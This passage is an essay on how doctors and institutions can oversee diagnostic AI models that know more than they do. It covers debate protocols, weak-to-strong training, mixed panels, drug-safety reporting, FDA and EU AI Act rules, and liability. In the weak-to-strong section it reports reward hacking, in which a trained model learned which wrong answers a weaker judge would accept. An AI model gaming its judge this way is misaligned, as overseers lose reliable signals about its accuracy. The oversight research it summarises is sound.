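Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and the four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. Teaching may not explain the whole gain, because no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves and the later puzzles may have been easier. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

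One idea combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The player who studied it found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles beforehand and in two of four afterwards. Teaching failed for another idea, playing for space while a pawn behind. A grandmaster found the right move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because it seemed to let the opponent keep the extra pawn. Schut and colleagues think human players give more weight than AlphaZero to material and king safety, and that these habits are hard to set aside.

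The players learned AlphaZero's ideas from examples, without anyone having to put them into words. Examples could also help convey the parts of a diagnosis that text can't. A base rate can be stated in one sentence, but a doctor can't learn it from any number of typical cases, because they show what a disease looks like and not how often it occurs.

A medical version would also run short of examples, because each disease would use up eight confirmed cases, four for the lesson and four for the final test. Even after their lessons, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles. They had learned something from it but were still far from able to check its moves.

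### Debate

Doctors don't have to learn everything a model has learned if they can get the relevant part when they need it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge will usually side with the honest model.

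The theory is encouraging about how little the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a form of debate called cross-examination. One model writes out every step of a calculation, and the other either accepts it or points to one step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge has to read at most

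log₂(s) + 3

bits of information, which is about 33 for a billion steps. The proof assumes that the second model can always find an error if there is one, and that the judge can recognise it.

The first experiments on debate let the debaters read a long story that the judge could not see, which put the judge in the position of a doctor who lacks the model's information. Early trials with short debates found no benefit. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a story and showed the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

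*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. According to a summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without it, while AI judges reached 76% and 48%.

These gains shrink when the judge can read the story too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that part of the benefit came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, and that the judge did not necessarily get better at checking arguments. Help with finding evidence would still be valuable to a doctor overseeing a model that has seen more cases, provided the evidence can be quoted.

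### Results from 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

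Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two critic-judge pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion rather than check it. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing after the first criticism.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who start with a false belief, a situation closer to that of an unknown base rate. They collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a wrong idea of the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose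 again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate on the same statements. With a single adviser it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate can therefore correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Among those who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

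AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a cheaper model could replace the doctor as judge.

Very weak judges may do better if the two advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and told the judge what they had agreed on. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

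### Facts that nobody can quote

In a hidden-text experiment, one sentence of the story may settle the question, and the judge can see this once a debater quotes it. Some medical disputes can be settled the same way. If two models give different answers about whether a child has a deletion on chromosome 22, one of them can quote the result from the laboratory report.

Now suppose the two models disagree about how common a disease is among 1,000 comparable patients. One quotes the records of ten patients who had it, and the other quotes the records of ten who did not. All 20 records are genuine, but they don't help the judge, because the models could have found ten of each whether 2% or 80% of the patients had the disease. The judge needs to know how many patients had it, which no single record contains.

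If a published count exists, a debater can quote it, and the argument is then about whether those patients resemble this one, which a doctor can judge quite well. Without a count, one debater can only assert that the figure is 1 in 5 while the other asserts 1 in 201, and the doctor has no way to check either. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, could check a criticism because they had the whole problem in front of them, though some seldom did.

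### Letting the judge search the cases

Letting the judge question the debaters doesn't seem to solve this. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy. Letting the judge look at the cases themselves is more promising.

The simplest way is to draw records at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a debate in which one model states probabilities, the other can dispute one of them, and the judge settles the dispute using random samples. To choose between 1 in 5 and 1 in 201, a doctor could read 30 randomly chosen records and accept the higher figure if at least two of the patients had the disease. This would give the right answer about 99% of the time, whichever figure was true.

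Random sampling is impractical for measuring very low frequencies. To tell whether a disease affects 1 in 100,000 people or 1 in a million, the doctor would have to read several hundred thousand records. A method related to cross-examination requires reading far fewer. Suppose that two models have read 50 million records, and one counts 500 patients with the disease while the other counts 50. Each model gives a count for each half of the records. Because their totals differ, their counts must differ for at least one half. They split that half again and repeat the process. After at most 26 splits, they have reached a single record on which they differ, and the doctor reads it.

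Ordinary software could count the cases if the records had reliable codes for every disease, but hospital codes leave out so many rare diseases that someone often has to read the notes to decide whether a patient had the disease. The debate is useful in those cases, but it depends on the honest model having read every record correctly. If the model has misread even a few of the 50 million, its opponent can lead the doctor to one of those. A random sample is less vulnerable because the opponent doesn't choose what the doctor sees.

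Neither method can correct a biased pool. If doctors are more likely to publish cases that show a certain sign, the pool will make the sign look more common than it is. Every published case may still be accurate, so an honest debater would have no false record to point to. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the related problem of long arguments whose flaw is too spread out for anyone to locate, but the flaw in a biased pool lies in the patients nobody wrote about, whose cases a debater can't cite.

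The doctor must also be able to search the pool. DeepRare's bank of 67,795 cases is searchable, and two models that disagree about it could narrow the dispute to a single case by halving the bank 17 times. But the bank contains only rare diseases, so it can't settle a dispute about ordinary causes. Knowledge that a language model absorbed from its training text is even harder to check, because the model can't produce the cases behind its estimates of what is common. Searchable records are useful to a doctor overseeing such a model mainly as an independent check on the frequencies it gives.

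### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Doctors also oversee models by providing judgments that developers use as training data. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues showed that this can work, and Elasky and colleagues cite their research as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

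Whether a model can outperform its supervisor depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same clinical picture, which indicates a rare disease with a probability of 83%. If doctors recognise this but mislabel 30% of the cases at random, most of the labels will still be for the rare disease, and a model that learns the most common label will be right more often than the doctors. The same denoising let a chess model outplay the people it learned from.

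But suppose the doctors believe the disease is fifty times rarer than it is. They will put its probability at 9% and label all 1,000 patients with something else. The labels agree perfectly, and a model that learns them well will repeat the doctors' mistake. A strong model might have learned how common the disease is in its earlier training, but the labels would teach it to answer as though it had not. More labels from the same doctors would make this worse.

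Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed a similar failure in mathematics. They trained a Google model by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The rewards kept rising, but the model's accuracy eventually fell because it was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. Adding a critic that argued against each answer kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

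The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the answer was wrong. A critic in mathematics can point to a faulty step for the judge to check, but a critic that tells doctors they have the wrong base rate needs records to show them.

Kenton and colleagues note that anyone who had the true answers would train on them. Laboratory tests can sometimes provide those answers for rare diseases. A confirmed diagnosis does not depend on what the doctor thought was likely, so even a few hundred confirmed cases from patients chosen at random could reveal an error that thousands of doctors' labels would repeat.

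## Oversight by panels, registries and regulators

When one doctor has seen too few cases to judge a model's answer, overseers can pool their cases, but how much this helps depends on the size of the pool. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in a million and each doctor sees 10,000 patients in a career. A group would need about 300 doctors for a 95% chance that at least one has seen the disease, and about 2,000 to have seen 20 patients with it between them. A panel of five or ten doctors can correct many mistakes, but it will seldom have seen enough patients to estimate a missing base rate. For the rarest diseases, someone has to collect reports from a whole country or continent.

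### Panels of doctors and models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested panels that combined physicians with language models. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors diagnose short written cases and then see the correct answer. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

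To combine the lists, software matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 83,000 disorders, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then received the score

score = Σ wᵢ ÷ rᵢ

where rᵢ is its position on list i and wᵢ is the weight of whoever wrote that list. A list that leaves the diagnosis out adds nothing. The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the panels on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many of them had answered only a few cases.

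| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis missing from the top five |
|---|---|
| One physician, on average | 49% |
| One language model | 34% to 54% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% |

Five physicians together missed fewer diagnoses than any single model, and panels that mixed physicians and models did better still. Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

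Zöller and colleagues attribute this to differences in the mistakes that people and models make. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five 55% to 65% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a second model is a less independent check on the first than a physician is. Because there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, wrong answers tend to be spread across many of them, which lets the correct diagnosis accumulate more points.

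But the method can fail when only the model identifies the disease. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.5 ranks the HSPB8 myopathy first, while two physicians with a weight of 1 each rank a more common muscular dystrophy first. The dystrophy wins by 2 points to 1.5, however good the model's evidence is. A fixed weight can't give the model more influence on very rare diseases, where it deserves more trust. Still, the myopathy is second on the panel's list, where a doctor can see it and order a genetic test. So for rare diseases, a panel is more useful for listing possible diagnoses than for choosing among them.

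The study can't show how often this happens, because the platform's editors may have left out very rare or difficult cases. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding physicians helped the best model least, so the benefit has probably shrunk as models have improved. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI assistance raised physicians' accuracy most for diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, where they did worst on their own. However, some physicians gave up correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong suggestions.

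Doctors trained in the same way make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel of people alone can improve on its members. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measured this effect with simulated committees. Individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority votes were right 70.5%. If the individuals' errors had been independent, the votes would have been right 75.6%. Shared errors therefore removed about two thirds of the possible gain.

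Panel members also need to answer separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. One of its datasets comes from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed 504 filmed bowel lesions without AI advice and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Because the AI did not influence the first diagnoses, researchers can combine them with the AI's own and compare the result with the diagnoses the endoscopists made after seeing the advice.

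Asking five doctors about every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues mention a cheaper option, which is to add a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. If that happened in 30 of 100 cases, the hospital would need 130 opinions instead of 500. But if the disease is very rare, the second doctor has probably never seen it either and may well side with the first.

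### Expert networks

A better way to build a panel is to choose members who already see referred patients. If 20 centres each serve five million people, they should have about 100 patients between them with a disease that affects 1 in a million. The European Reference Networks, which the European Union launched in 2017, work this way. They are 24 networks of specialised hospitals, including one for neuromuscular disease. A doctor can submit a patient's records, and specialists in several countries discuss the case online.

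Other networks pool patient cases instead of opinions. The Matchmaker Exchange links databases so that a doctor who suspects a certain gene can find colleagues whose patients have variants in it. Two doctors with one patient each may together have enough evidence to show that the gene causes the disease.

These networks are slow. Someone has to obtain the patient's consent, assemble the records and find specialists with time to read them, which can take weeks or months, whereas a model can answer in minutes. The networks also have limited capacity. In 2018 Splinter and colleagues described the first patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the American programme mentioned earlier. Doctors had referred 1,519 people, of whom the network had accepted 601, finished evaluating 382 and diagnosed 132. Even this national panel of experts relied mostly on sequencing patients' genes, which produced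 98 of the diagnoses, while clinical review alone produced 15.

A hospital can't send every answer from a diagnostic model through such a network, but it could send the most important disagreements, such as whether a suspected disease is common enough among comparable patients to justify a dangerous biopsy.

### Drug safety as a precedent

Since the 1960s, drug regulators have had to oversee risks that no individual doctor can judge. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it. A doctor who prescribes it to 200 patients has about a 2% chance of seeing a case, and even then would have little reason to blame the drug. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people still has only a 26% chance of including a case.

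After the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, many countries began asking doctors to report suspected side effects to a central office. Regulators now screen these reports by computer. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which shows whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. In this invented example, the drug is new:

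| Reports about | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

If a and b are the two counts for the new drug and c and d are those for all other drugs, then

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Liver failure accounts for 2% of reports about the new drug and 0.2% of reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. The example easily meets the three criteria that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001 for treating a combination of drug and reaction as a signal: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

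A signal is only a reason to investigate. Reviewers remove duplicate reports and read the rest. They check whether the liver failure began after the patient started the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether another drug or an infection could explain it. If they still suspect the drug, researchers usually turn to health records that show how many people took it, because they can't calculate the risk from reports alone. A committee then decides whether to add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it. None of these people needs to have treated a patient with the side effect.

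Many signals turn out not to be new side effects. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 recently introduced drugs in Britain, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that regulators already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation.

The system also has well-known failures:

- Doctors report few of the cases they see. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, the ten reports in the example would represent about 170 cases. Publicity can cause the opposite problem by producing a sudden rush of reports about one drug.
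- One notorious drug can hide another. If an older drug added 2,000 reports to the comparison group, 1,800 of them about liver failure, the event would make up almost 2% of reports about other drugs too. The new drug's PRR would fall from 10 to about 1.
- Reporting works badly when the side effect is a common illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older patients anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug.

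Hospitals could screen reports about diagnostic models in the same way, with the model in place of the drug and a missed disease in place of the side effect. Five hospitals that each notice one missed case of the same disease could then discover a pattern that none would see alone. Under-reporting would probably be worse than it is for drugs, because liver failure brings a patient to hospital, while a missed rare disease may go unnoticed for decades. The PRR can also show only that one model is worse than the others. If all the models learned from the same case reports and miss the same disease, the ratio for each will be about 1. Finding an error they all share requires a source that doesn't depend on the models, such as confirmed genetic results.

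A patient registry that records every known case of a disease, including cases without the typical signs, can supply the frequencies that an individual doctor lacks. It can still leave out undiagnosed patients.

### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, software that helps diagnose disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In effect, Congress let review by the individual professional replace review by the FDA.

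The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language:

- the intended users and patients, and the information that the software needs
- how the developer built and tested the software, and on what data, so that a doctor can judge whether those patients resemble their own
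- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing test results

Several of the FDA's examples concern advice based on pooled data. One program ranks cancer drugs using many clinical studies. It qualifies for the exemption because the doctor receives the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments doesn't qualify, because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches. Another program learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinics to suggest what to do after a mammogram. It doesn't qualify either, because the doctor can't tell which facts about the patient it used, which mattered most, or whether the cases resemble the doctor's own patients.

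A system with a searchable bank of cases could probably meet this standard, since it can show which patients it matched and where they came from. A language model that learned from its cases in training would have more difficulty, because it can't list them. The recommended description of the data could also reveal a wrong base rate. A family doctor who read that 27% of the cases behind a screening tool were rare diseases would have reason to doubt its alerts.

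But a doctor could receive everything the FDA recommends and still be unable to tell whether a diagnosis is right. The legal condition concerns what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do, and the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test this with users. A stricter test would measure how many planted errors doctors catch.

The FDA also does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, if the program meets the guidance's other conditions. Whether the alternatives are improbable depends on base rates, so a doctor who doesn't know the base rates can't tell whether the program was right to offer only one diagnosis.

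The exemption excludes software for urgent decisions, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for a recommendation and automation bias grows under pressure. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is urgent. The exemption also excludes software that analyses genetic sequences or lists of variants. A commercial version of the Boston study's model, which worked from a table of variants, would therefore probably remain a device, while a version of DeepRare that used only symptoms might be exempt.

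The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but this duty doesn't cover software that isn't legally a device. The exemption therefore relies on individual doctors to catch errors while removing one way of pooling the errors they catch.

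### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union requires both individual review and regulation. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also explicitly requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

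These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group, so the later date applies to most diagnostic software. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

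The content of the duty could change too. The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit several articles, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify when this applies. The European Union also softened the Act's rule on training, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

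A model with a large advantage from pooling cases can meet much of Article 14. A calibration table can describe the model's limits, and anyone can press a button to reject an answer, but knowing when to press it is difficult. Awareness of automation bias doesn't solve this, since planted errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI. In 2025 the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the Act for requiring awareness of the bias while doing too little about its causes in the design of systems and the conditions in which people use them.

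However, Article 14 doesn't require a single person to check each answer. It refers to "natural persons" and requires measures that suit the risk and the setting. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. A hospital could reasonably argue that a specialist who checks the findings and an audit team that checks the frequencies oversee a diagnostic model more effectively than the specialist could alone. No court has yet ruled on whether that would satisfy Article 14.

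### Green's objection

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable. An agency can promise that a person will have the final word and so adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. The developer and the agency can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

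Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that any promised human oversight works in practice. The public would then be able to review and approve the agency's justification before the algorithm is used.

People sometimes do catch errors, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did. This limits Green's claim but doesn't refute it, because those staff could look up the facts behind a faulty score, and a doctor usually can't check a base rate that way.

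Another reply is to improve the overseers' position. In *Institutionalised distrust* (2024), Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail, using collective decisions, limited terms and duties to give reasons. Panels and outside audits fit this approach. Laux's proposal is fairly close to Green's own remedy, since both would have institutions check whether the overseers do their job.

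Green worries that a human reviewer makes a bad tool seem legitimate. In medicine, unlike in Green's main examples, a model that gains a lot from pooling cases may be better than its reviewer. Requiring review can then also harm patients by letting doctors reject correct diagnoses, as they did in the RareLens study. Both harms occur because nobody has tested whether the reviewer improves the result.

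Green's demand for evidence seems right, but for rare diseases the evidence would have to come from groups of diseases, because each disease has too few patients. A regulator that required evidence for each one would keep useful tools from the people who have waited longest for a diagnosis. The evidence would also have to include tests of how well reviewers catch planted errors.

### Dividing the work

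*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for oversight that doesn't leave everything to one reviewer. It separates the task that people do with the AI from the oversight of that task, then divides the oversight into layers. The paper's example is an AI system that looks for bleeding in head scans. The last column of the table applies the same division to a rare-disease model.

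| Layer | Who does it for head scans | Work for a rare-disease model |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reading the scans | Check the patient's findings, add missing ones, order a decisive test |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Check base rates and calibration, look for diseases the model misses |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Decide where the hospital may use the model, and require repairs or withdrawal |

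The specialist no longer has to know how common the disease is, because people who can see thousands of answers at once are responsible for that. They can't examine the patient, so they depend on the specialist to report answers that look wrong. A radiologist, for example, can override one answer and also report the pattern to the safety team.

Gaube and colleagues list conditions for each layer that help find gaps. Overseers must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and practical means to act on it. A specialist with a rare-disease model may have the authority to reject an answer but not know the frequency needed to interpret it. An audit team may know the frequency but have no power to suspend the model. A hospital that filled in the table accurately might find that it had appointed someone to every layer, but that nobody could both recognise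 a wrong base rate and correct it.

The framework also distinguishes three levels of success, from least to most demanding: a person takes over when the AI fails, the person detects its errors, and the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The experiments on doctors reviewing stronger models suggest that the third is rare when each case has a single reviewer, so a hospital shouldn't assume it will reach that level.

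Dividing the work also creates risks. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. They also tried the template on three other uses, but only on paper. Nobody has yet shown that organising oversight this way reduces harm to patients.

### Who is liable

Gaube and colleagues also warn that organisations may turn individual overseers into scapegoats, a concern Green shares. The risk depends on whom courts blame when a doctor follows or overrides a model. Courts have decided few such cases, so most of the evidence comes from legal analysis and experiments with potential jurors.

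Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote in 2019 that American malpractice law generally holds doctors liable only for harm that results from departing from standard care. A doctor therefore risks liability by following a model's unusual advice if it turns out badly, but is fairly safe ignoring unusual advice that was right. This would encourage doctors to use a model only to confirm what they already planned to do, which would waste most of the advantage it gains from pooling cases.

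Potential jurors seem to judge doctors' use of AI advice differently. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, doctors got no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

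A 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues dealt more directly with diagnosis. Participants read about a radiologist who was sued after missing a brain haemorrhage or a lung cancer. In the haemorrhage case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality, compared with about 56% if the radiologist had used no AI. Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they learned how often the system raised false alarms. This is a good reason for hospitals to keep audits of their AI tools, because a doctor who can show that most of a tool's alerts are wrong has a better defence for rejecting one.

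These are judgements about short stories, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Still, the judgements suggest that a doctor who wrongly overrides a model takes a considerable legal risk, because the model's correct answer stays on record. The legally safest course may then be to investigate every suggestion. A blood test does little harm, but a model like the one in Boston can propose dozens of candidates for every correct diagnosis, and a clinic that pursued them all would have less time for other patients.

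Liability can also fall on the developer. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient normally has to prove that the product was defective and that it caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. Developer liability suits errors that come from the pooled cases. If a model used the wrong base rate, for example, the developer could have found the error by auditing thousands of answers, but a doctor who saw only one of them could not. The model doesn't weaken the case for blaming a doctor who overlooked a finding that anyone examining the patient would have noticed.
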